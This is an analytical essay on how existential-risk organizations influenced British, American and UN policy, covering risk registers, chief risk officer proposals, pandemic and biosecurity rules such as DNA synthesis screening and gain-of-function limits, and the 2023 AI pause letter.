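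A group that marks ideas down for difficulty will tend to drop coercive ones, whatever it thinks of coercion, because states resist them. The mild list in the 2017 report is therefore good evidence of what the group asked for at the time, but weaker evidence of what it would ask for if governments became more willing.

The idea of a new crime appears again in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which ends with some fifty policy and research recommendations. One is to investigate making the deliberate or reckless imposition of extinction risk an international crime. Many of the others call for scientific research, for example on supervolcanoes or nuclear winter. The policy items include renewing the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia, taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, and giving international nuclear inspectors more capacity. Ord also recommends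 that every major power appoint a senior official to track and respond to existential risks foreseeable within 20 years. Apart from the proposed crime, these are routine reforms or conventional arms control, and taking missiles off alert would even reduce the executive's readiness to use force.

In 2019 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a guide for national officials on understanding global catastrophic risk, the first of a planned series. It blamed short political horizons, and bureaucracies that lacked technical expertise, managed risk poorly and failed to imagine unfamiliar events. It grouped its policy options under five aims:

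- to improve the everyday practice of risk management;
- to help decision-makers take account of risk and the future, so that analysis leads to action;
- to study extreme risks together as well as one by one;
- to make better use of futures analysis, meaning the systematic study of how events might develop;
- to strengthen the government's own science and research.

All five are routine reform. The authors thought some political systems might need structural change, but they told officials not to wait for it.

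Understanding a risk does not always lead a government to prepare for it. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. Nobody made sure that the gaps were fixed, and four years later the government had still not carried out central lessons of the exercise. One participant blamed a "lack of will" while Brexit and other priorities occupied ministers.

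### Why a risk matrix undervalues rare catastrophes

A risk register is a government's list of the dangers its country faces. Britain has a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a shorter public one, the National Risk Register. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how officials compiled the classified version at the time. For each danger, they wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", estimated its likelihood over the next two years, scored its impact, and plotted both on a grid.

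An invented example shows how such a grid can mislead. Suppose officials score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and each band covers values ten times as large as the band below. A likelihood of 5 means a chance above 10 per cent in two years, and an impact of 5 means more than 10,000 deaths. The officials rank their risks by multiplying the two scores, as many organizations do.

| | Severe flood | National catastrophe |
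|---|---|---|
| Chance in the next two years | 25% | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| Deaths if it happens | 200 | 20 million |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 2 |
| Impact score | 3 | 5 |
| Likelihood × impact | 15 | 10 |
| Expected deaths in two years | 50 | 10,000 |

The flood ranks higher, although the catastrophe's expected death toll is 200 times as large. Much of the error comes from the top impact band, which has no upper limit, so 20,000 deaths and 20 million deaths both score 5. If the scale continued upwards, 20 million deaths would score 8, and the catastrophe would lead by 16 to 15. The rest of the error comes from multiplying the scores. Scores that stand for powers of ten should be added, which on the extended scale puts the catastrophe ahead by 10 to 8, a roughly hundredfold difference.

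The two-year horizon adds to the problem. A constant risk of 1 in 2,000 every two years comes to about 2 per cent over an 80-year life, but it would not look urgent in any single edition of the register. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the assessment, had defended the short horizon earlier in the inquiry, saying that uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks and that a shorter timeframe allows a more detailed account of each risk.

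He had a point, because nobody can measure the likelihood of an event that has never happened. The committee noted that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the catastrophe's likelihood in the example above were overestimated tenfold, its expected deaths would still be 20 times the flood's. If it were overestimated a thousandfold, the flood would deserve its higher ranking. Several witnesses therefore wanted planners to focus less on likelihood and more on consequences. A solar storm, a cyberattack and a physical attack on the grid could all cut off electricity for weeks, and the same stores of fuel, food and medicine would help in each case.

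The 2017 public register gave new infectious diseases four out of five for likelihood, the same as pandemic influenza, but underestimated their impact. It estimated up to 100 deaths from a new disease and up to 750,000 from influenza. In the later debate on the report, the committee's chairman compared the figure of 100 with the roughly 211,000 deaths that followed from Covid-19 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The failure was therefore not neglect of a rare event, as is often claimed. A longer time horizon would not have corrected the estimate, but several different scenarios for each disease might have. Three current or former chief scientific advisers recommended using more than one.

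### The three lines of defence

Even a perfect risk register can inform people without making them act. To address this, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021) borrows a structure from finance and other private industries. One group of staff manages each risk day to day, a second checks that the first does this properly, and an independent third audits the whole arrangement.

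Ord's first line consisted of eight "risk ownership units" of two to six civil servants, each inside an existing department or agency. They would cover AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cyber security, the electricity grid, research on extreme risks, the government's own risk management, and international work. The grid unit would prepare for solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and hacking. Each unit could write plans and press colleagues to adopt them, but it would have no power over other departments, and none over the public beyond what its own department already had. Ministers would remain answerable for the risks assigned to them.

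The second line was a chief risk officer, one senior official, supported by an office, who would answer for how the whole government manages its gravest risks. The officer could make a particular minister responsible for a risk, check the resulting plan, and hold the minister to account for it. Officials rarely have such power over elected politicians, but it was limited. Ord proposed a fund of £4.14 million a year for the officer's first changes, but no right to spend a department's own budget, overrule a minister's policy, or give orders to citizens and companies. He did not say what would happen to a minister who accepted responsibility for a risk and then did nothing.

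The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute with a staff of 13. It would be legally independent and would audit the government's preparations and publish advice, but it could not give orders. Its role was not clearly separate from the second line's. Ord made the chief risk officer's office responsible for carrying out the institute's recommendations, although he also wrote that the officer would decide which to adopt. The institute's head would also chair the committee to which the officer reported. The institute could therefore end up auditing plans it had largely designed.

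The whole structure counts as routine reform under the five questions. Ministers could create most of it by reorganizing government, no emergency would trigger it, a later government could abolish it, Parliament could question it, and it would restrict nobody's rights. Cremer and Kemp's objection about who gives the advice still applies. Ord wanted to staff the institute partly with experts from the small academic field of extreme risks, and to let it raise its own money, which could come from that field's existing donors.

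A planning office can also prepare harsh measures without having the power to impose them. In Ord's paper, two Cambridge researchers complain that Britain's influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. A chief risk officer who took the complaint seriously would ask the health department to write one. A lockdown would still need a legal basis, and Parliament could debate its limits before the next pandemic instead of during it. The plan would have to be public to make a lockdown safer rather than just easier to order, and the Lords committee found that Whitehall kept far too much of its risk assessment secret.

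### What it would cost

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience adopted the three-lines design in its advice to ministers. In *Future Proof*, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) priced many of their recommendations so that the Treasury could consider them in that year's spending review. The table groups those prices and shows the results of the four-class test.

| Recommendation | Cost per year | Class |
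|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence and a better national risk assessment | £8.3 million | Routine reform |
| A "red team" to run disaster scenarios and look for weaknesses | £0.8 million | Routine reform |
| An authority to regulate the safety of military software | £5 million | Routine reform, since it would bind the armed forces and their purchasing |
| Free or subsidized computing for AI safety and socially useful research | £35 million | Routine reform |
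| Monitoring AI progress, hiring experts and testing systems | £2.3 million | Routine reform |
| Coordination and preparedness against biological threats | £2 million, plus a £3 million prize | Routine reform |
| Total of the priced items | £53.4 million, plus the prize | |

The computing accounts for about two-thirds of the total cost. Several larger items had no cost estimate, including extra research funding and an evaluation of how to strengthen the electricity grid. Another item without an estimate was plainly coercive. It called for screening all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens and regulating the machines that make DNA.

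They compared these sums with the cost of Covid-19 to the British government, which they put at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. On that figure, the three lines of defence would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of another such loss by about one in 36,000. That is a small reduction, but they had no direct evidence that appointing a chief risk officer would achieve it. The argument has the same weakness as the one for Shulman and Thornley's package, though much less money is at stake.

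A less visible proposal was to change the Treasury's discount rate, which determines how much officials value future benefits when they compare projects. At a constant 3.5 per cent a year, preventing £1 billion of damage 50 years from now is worth about £180 million today. Ord and colleagues wanted a lower rate that fell faster over time, with no deduction merely because people prefer to have things sooner. They also wanted the Treasury to acknowledge that its formula does not work for disasters big enough to shrink the economy. This is also a routine reform, but it could shift more money than everything in the table because the rate applies to all kinds of public projects.

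*Future Proof* also recommended that Britain press internationally for spending targets on extreme risks, similar to NATO's target for defence, and for annual meetings of national chief risk officers. It backed a proposal by the lawyer Guglielmo Verdirame for a Treaty on Risks to the Future of Humanity, supported by a series of UN Security Council resolutions. The treaty proposal is harder to classify. A treaty that set up a forum and a reporting duty would be routine reform, but the Security Council can bind states, impose sanctions and authorize force, and the report did not specify which of these powers, if any, the resolutions would use. This proposal left more room for stronger measures later than any of the report's other recommendations.

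### What British ministers accepted

In July 2021 the Cabinet Office invited evidence for a new national resilience strategy, and the minister responsible, Penny Mordaunt, said the government needed to understand the Oxford institute's work. In September Boris Johnson, the prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations. Researchers at the Cambridge centre welcomed both the strategy and the speech in their reply to the Cabinet Office.

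That reply, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), partly answers Cremer and Kemp's criticism. It warned that officials and the public might rank risks differently, and recommended citizens' assemblies to inform the government's decisions. It also cited as a success the all-party parliamentary group on future generations, an informal association of MPs and peers set up after researchers at the centre proposed it. The link between proposal and result is unusually direct, but such groups have no formal powers.

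In December 2021, after hearing 85 witnesses, the Lords committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside the ordinary departments and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, commission research and audit the country's readiness. The committee also wanted a spending target for resilience, less secrecy, and a risk assessment covering more than the next two years. It rejected a resilience minister. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, had told it that such a minister would never be senior enough to make a chancellor pay for something that was not happening.

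Existential-risk organizations were connected to this inquiry in several ways. Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary and a visiting researcher at the centre, sat on the committee. Both had endorsed *Future Proof* in its opening pages, as had two witnesses, Letwin and Toby Harris. Researchers from the Oxford and Cambridge centres also gave evidence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister replying for the government in the Lords debate of January 2023 described Rees as the report's father, or perhaps grandfather.

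Many people outside the field wanted something similar. Letwin and the statistician David Spiegelhalter both asked the committee for an independent body. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) mentions several recent calls for the post. MPs made another, according to Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*, after finding that nobody in government was responsible for forming an overall view of risks that cut across departments. The organizations can show that they took part and that people they had persuaded were present, but not that the recommendation would have been missing without them.

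The committee also departed from Ord's design by putting the chief risk officer in charge of the auditing body, so that one office would occupy both the second and third lines of defence, and by not proposing a power to assign risks to ministers. After the report, Ord and the heads of the Cambridge and London centres responded in a joint note, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. They compared the chief risk officer to a conductor, who isn't expected to play a solo. They welcomed the recommendation but insisted on clearly separating the official who oversees risk management from the people who review it.

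In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers accepted the smaller recommendations. They agreed to have a cabinet-level subcommittee on resilience, which they had already set up to replace one suspended in 2019. They supported investment in resilience in principle, but did not accept a spending target. They promised "further consideration" of the new office and the chief risk officer, but worried that a new post might weaken the accountability of the people already responsible for each risk. Ord's plan addressed this by leaving departments responsible for their risks and having the officer only check on them. The danger is still real, though, and the Global Priorities Project had raised much the same concern in 2017.

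The promised strategy appeared in December 2022 as the UK Government Resilience Framework. It created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office to guide practice and promote standards across government, and committed the government to an annual statement to Parliament. Like the proposed chief risk officer, the Head of Resilience was a single named official, but the post sat inside the Cabinet Office and had neither the power to assign risks to ministers, which Ord had proposed, nor the independence that the Lords wanted. The risk assessment changed more. By the time of the August 2023 public register, officials were assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two, though they kept the two-year horizon for deliberate attacks. In July 2025 the government published a Resilience Action Plan and a separate analysis of slow-moving, long-term risks. The plan still included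 no chief risk officer, a year after the official Covid-19 inquiry had recommended an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

### Washington and the United Nations

The United States went further by legislating. In 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and that December Congress passed a version of it as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization on a global scale, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its definition of existential risk is narrower than the one most existential-risk organizations use, because it leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery.

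The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess these risks within a year and then every ten years. They must also write a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe and test it in an exercise. The senators' original bill would have created an interagency committee to do the assessment, but Congress dropped the committee. The Act is a routine reform, since the final text gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

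The RAND Corporation, a research organization that runs a centre for the homeland security department, published the first assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The assessment covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and RAND concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. The Act's vocabulary clearly came from the existential-risk field, but the wording does not show which organization, if any, shaped the bill, because senators could have taken the terms directly from published research.

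In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for crises that spread across many countries and sectors, such as a pandemic that also disrupts trade and food supplies. It was the closest proposal in this period to an emergency power. A policy brief of March 2023 proposed that member states authorize the Secretary-General in advance to convene the platform when a sufficiently serious shock occurred. The platform would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited period, and would not be a new permanent body.

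Under the four-class test, the platform has the form of an emergency power but little of the force that makes such powers worrying. The Secretary-General could have convened governments and asked them for commitments, but could not have closed a border, requisitioned supplies or overridden national law. A British minister ordering an evacuation under the Civil Contingencies Act has far more power over individuals.

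Some governments still feared that the platform would enlarge the Secretary-General's authority at their expense, and negotiators removed it from the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. In the Pact, states instead affirmed the Secretary-General's existing role in convening them during a crisis and asked for ideas on how the UN could respond better to "complex global shocks", within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. The Assembly also adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, similar to the statement the Global Priorities Project had suggested seven years earlier, but it did not create a UN office for existential risk.

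## 2017 to 2026: biosecurity spending, laboratory rules and the Biological Weapons Convention

Existential-risk organizations made specific requests about pandemics well before Covid-19, and they worried mainly about engineered ones. The Global Priorities Project explained this concern in 2017 by noting that, of 833 plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500, biologists attribute fewer than 4 per cent to infectious disease. None of the mammals or amphibians among them lived all over the world, as humans do. A pathogen that kills its hosts very quickly also tends to stop spreading, but biotechnology might allow someone to design one that avoids this trade-off. The project recommended international exercises because most existing plans assumed a modest outbreak in one country.

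### Pandemic budgets

The largest spending proposals were in the United States. Gabe Bankman-Fried founded the lobbying group Guarding Against Pandemics in 2020 with money from his brother Sam, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The group campaigned for $30 billion of federal spending on pandemic prevention. President Joe Biden proposed the same amount in March 2021 and larger amounts later.

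| Date | White House request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | $30 billion over four years | Left it out of that year's infrastructure law |
| September 2021 | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years | Did not fund the plan |
| March 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | Passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House preparedness office but no such fund |

Shulman and Thornley put the American cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion. At that figure, the last request would have paid for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by about 0.11 percentage points. The programme was easy to defend on cost-benefit grounds, but Congress turned it down less than two years after Covid-19 began to ease. The lobbying group lost its main backer when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

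Much of the money would have gone to vaccines, treatments and tests. Existential-risk organizations also wanted better disease surveillance through metagenomics, which means reading all the genetic material in a sample to find pathogens nobody thought to test for. The £3 million prize in *Future Proof* was for a version that hospitals could use. In 2021 a group of American scientists, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, proposed a much larger "Nucleic Acid Observatory" to monitor wastewater and rivers across the United States. They estimated it would cost about $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. Congress funded nothing on that scale, and the project has run pilots, mainly on philanthropic money.

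Spending on protective equipment, like the other spending described here, is routine reform. The equipment appeals for the same reason as metagenomics, since a good respirator works against an airborne pathogen even if no one has seen it before. Shulman and Thornley included it in their package, as did the White House in its September 2021 plan.

British ministers put a single politician in charge of biological risk, which they would not do for extreme risks in general. The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 created that post and a system for monitoring threats, as HSToday's *UK to Launch ‘Biothreats Radar’ While Addressing the Risks of Biotechnology* describes. The strategy aims to make the country resilient to a spectrum of biological threats by 2030, a goal restated in the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report*. Ministers said that about £1.5 billion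 a year of government spending supported the strategy, but they did not announce a comparable amount of new money. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* said the real test was whether investment would match the ambition.

Some later government decisions resemble the advice in *Future Proof*. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, its recommendations included a National Centre for Biosecurity to prepare for the full range of biological threats. In June 2025 the government announced £1 billion for a similarly named National Biosecurity Centre, but the money is for rebuilding the animal-disease laboratories at Weybridge, which needed replacing anyway. The health service has also begun to extend rapid metagenomic testing from one London hospital to others. Neither decision is good evidence that the organizations changed what ministers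 did.

British ministers have, however, adopted some of the field's language. In the foreword to the UK government's 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, they called biological risks "an existential threat to our way of life". This may well be securitization by Floyd's definition. The strategy itself proposes routine reforms to central leadership, scientific capacity and diplomacy.

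### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. In *The Precipice*, Ord put its annual budget at $1.4 million. He recommended raising it to $80 million, in line with the Chemical Weapons Convention's budget, with a matching increase in staff and the power to investigate suspected breaches. The proposed budget is less than a thousandth of what Biden asked Congress for in 2022.

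More money and staff would be routine reform. An inspection power would go further and amount to coercive regulation, because inspectors can enter a private vaccine factory only if national law obliges the owner to let them in. It would mainly affect governments, companies and laboratories, and hardly affect the general public at all.

Governments tried to agree on a system for verifying compliance with the convention between 1995 and 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. The first objection is serious because the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a weapons programme may need little space, so a clean inspection proves less than it would at a chemical plant. Supporters of verification answer that inspections make cheating harder and more expensive,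 and help innocent states clear themselves. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, and the convention had no inspectorate to examine the accusation and publish its findings.

That December the member states added one post to the convention's three-person support unit and set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree on two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. It had hoped to finish its work by the end of 2025 but did not.

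The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organization founded in 2001 to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, followed the talks. After the August 2026 session, its *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described progress on the science body, including how often it would report to member states. Delegations still disagreed sharply about transfers of biological materials and equipment. Some wanted easier access for peaceful uses, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. The group had five negotiating days left before a 2027 review conference to finish its recommendations, which cover seven areas, including verification.

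When the group met again on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that biological weapons could cause "a catastrophe from which the world might never recover", which comes close to the definition of existential risk. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) also reported that he complained the convention still had no permanent science body, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance. After four years of talks, the members had not yet agreed on even the scientific committee.

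### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to learn how a virus might evolve and to prepare vaccines. The altered pathogen could escape, or someone could misuse the published method. The United States stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a new review process.

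The organizations asked for modest changes. *Future Proof* recommended "increased caution" before gain-of-function experiments, and Ord wanted more openness about accidents in high-containment laboratories. Neither proposed a ban like the one President Donald Trump introduced in May 2025, when he ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Suspicion that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory influenced the order much more than any think tank's report did.

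The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026 and replaced a 2024 system for overseeing risky research, according to ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department.

The policy prohibits federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or escape immunity, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Work that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding after an independent board reviews it. Researchers must certify in writing whether their work falls under the rules.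 If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognize and report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

Whether a project falls under the ban depends heavily on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences". Laboratories routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines. This changes which hosts the viruses can infect, so a cautious university might now refuse to submit such a proposal. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules and commented on the Global Priorities Project's 2017 report, thought the new policy could prove too loose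 or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the prohibition itself. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

These objections are partly about which research a ban should cover and partly about how much the research helps. A ban would do little harm if altered viruses have seldom led to a vaccine that scientists couldn't have developed another way, but if they often have, it could leave the country less prepared for a natural outbreak. Under the policy, reviewers weigh the benefits of borderline projects, and the question is settled in advance for the rest.

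The policy works as coercive regulation because a biologist whose laboratory depends on federal grants can hardly ignore a five-year exclusion. On a narrow reading, it is a budget decision and therefore routine reform, since refusing to pay for an experiment does not make it illegal. It differs from other coercive regulation in an important way, because Congress did not vote on the seven outcomes and a later president can rewrite them. Privately funded work at institutions without federal money remains outside the ban, and the administration acknowledged that it would need legislation to change this.

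The temporary suspension is closer to an emergency measure, since it began on the president's order and had no fixed end date. It continues until agencies set up the review system and publish their own guidance, which they have 180 days from July 2026 to do. The policy also loosens control in declared public health or agricultural emergencies, when officials can ask for a faster review of research needed for the response.

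### Prohibiting mirror bacteria before they exist

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

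The scientists feared that immune systems would largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium, because many defences work by recognizing molecular shapes. Viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. It could therefore spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought making one would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody be allowed to pursue research with that goal, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe. They would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

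Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. Others, including Esvelt, were biosecurity specialists, so the warning came partly from within the field of catastrophic risk. Unlike most of the requests in this section, though, the prohibition would stop the work of some of the people asking for it.

Mirror bacteria are also a useful case in Bostrom's dispute with Cremer and Kemp over whether societies can refuse a technology. Nobody buys mirror bacteria and no industry depends on them, so a ban now would cost far less than one introduced after companies had built factories. This limits how far the lesson applies, because most dangerous technologies attract money long before people agree that they are dangerous.

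The July 2026 American policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes that federal money may not support. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had passed a law against the research by that summer, and that scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature. It is hard to decide where a path towards a mirror cell begins. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would be valuable for making drugs but would also bring a complete mirror organism closer. The scientists seeking restrictions asked for the research to be prohibited whoever paid for it, which would be coercive regulation, but the United States has so far adopted only the restriction on funding.

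### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a sequence as text to a supplier, which assembles the molecule. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemically synthesized DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American safeguards since then as a series of reactive steps. Leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily.

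To screen orders, suppliers use software to compare each one with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the material. A match normally leads to more questions, because vaccine researchers need such sequences too. Suppliers can also keep records so that investigators can trace an order later.

*The Precipice* and *Future Proof* both recommended that screening cover all DNA synthesis. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways governments can pursue this: voluntary guidance, conditions attached to public funding and purchasing, and a general legal duty. The United Kingdom and the United States together now provide an example of each, though one is still a bill before the Senate.

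| Measure | Who has to comply | Enforcement | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Nobody | None | Routine reform |
| US policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, and the law against defrauding the government | Coercive regulation in effect, imposed through funding |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (proposed) | All suppliers selling to US customers | Audits and adversarial tests | Coercive regulation |

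In October 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British existential-risk organization, ran a workshop for the UK government's science department on how to put screening of synthetic nucleic acids into practice. *Overcoming challenges with synthetic nucleic acid screening implementation*, by Nelson and Rose, summarizes the workshop. A year later the government published its voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the centre released a cost-benefit analysis of screening. Patrick Vallance, a minister, told the House of Lords that the centre had been invited to present the analysis to the department and that it sat on one of the department's advisory panels (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026)). By August 2026 ministers were considering a legal requirement, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The centre clearly had access to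 the officials concerned, but ministers' growing worry about AI and biological weapons may have mattered as much.

In the United States, Trump's May 2025 order also required a new screening policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science grants must use only certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening systems with simulated attacks. Benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved screener has not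 authorized, apart from limited offline use under tested conditions. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

Their main gap is the private market. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut one that does. The bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover all suppliers selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills pending in both chambers and pass a law early in the session that begins in January 2027. Major American suppliers have endorsed universal screening, and a law would impose the same costs on their competitors. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture but also expects that American market rules could spread screening abroad without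 a treaty.

Even a universal rule would leave weaknesses. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported American experts' concerns about orders split among suppliers, machines already in laboratories, and ways of altering a pathogen that do not require new synthetic DNA. NIST's budget for the work was also uncertain. According to The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, but AI can help design a sequence that looks different and keeps a dangerous function. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University therefore regards screening as one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

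The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set targets that accept some of these limits. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the first target were only just met and the second applied only to firms that screen, about 28 per cent of providers would still miss a dangerous order. The targets also include "strategic ambiguity", keeping enough information private that an attacker cannot tell which providers would miss one. The reasoning is sound, but this secrecy also makes failures harder for journalists and legislators to find. Cremer and Kemp's warning about secrecy in nuclear policy applies here on a much smaller scale.

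### Quarantine, lockdown and surveillance powers

None of the biosecurity recommendations described here would give governments a new power to impose lockdowns, quarantine people or track their movements. The closest are Bostrom's call for quarantine rehearsals and the Cambridge researchers' complaint that there was no lockdown plan, and both concern preparation.

This is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears, because governments already had the power to impose lockdowns. British ministers imposed most of the English lockdown rules in 2020 under a 1984 public health act. An organization that expected a severe pandemic did not need to lobby for such powers and could concentrate on masks, vaccines and early warning, which might make lockdowns unnecessary. But early warning can also give a government reason to close a city sooner.

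Ord recommended giving the World Health Organization more funding and more powers to respond to new pandemics through surveillance, diagnosis and control, but he did not specify the powers. In May 2025, the organization's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement with a clause stating that the agreement gives the secretariat no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

The organizations mostly requested surveillance of pathogens. A wastewater sample mixes material from thousands of households, so it identifies a disease without identifying the patient, although sampling a single building would come closer to identifying someone. DNA screening, however, does monitor named people. In June 2026 a large group of scientists, AI company executives and former officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid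 Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They wanted suppliers to keep sequence data even for orders that look harmless on their own, so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the initial check. Two general think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized the letter. Under the November 2026 policy, approved screeners must send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Customers for synthetic DNA are a small group compared with everyone who would have worn Bostrom's freedom tag, but the monitoring is permanent and begins before anyone suspects a crime.

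## 2023 to 2026: the pause letter, and proposals for AI licensing, liability and incident reporting

Advocates of AI regulation had much less to build on than advocates of rules for synthetic DNA, which the leading suppliers were already screening. In early 2023, American law required no outside assessment before a company released a powerful AI model. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to stop work on more powerful models while governments caught up.

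### The pause letter and the policy paper

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, they wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

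During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and the executive directors of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

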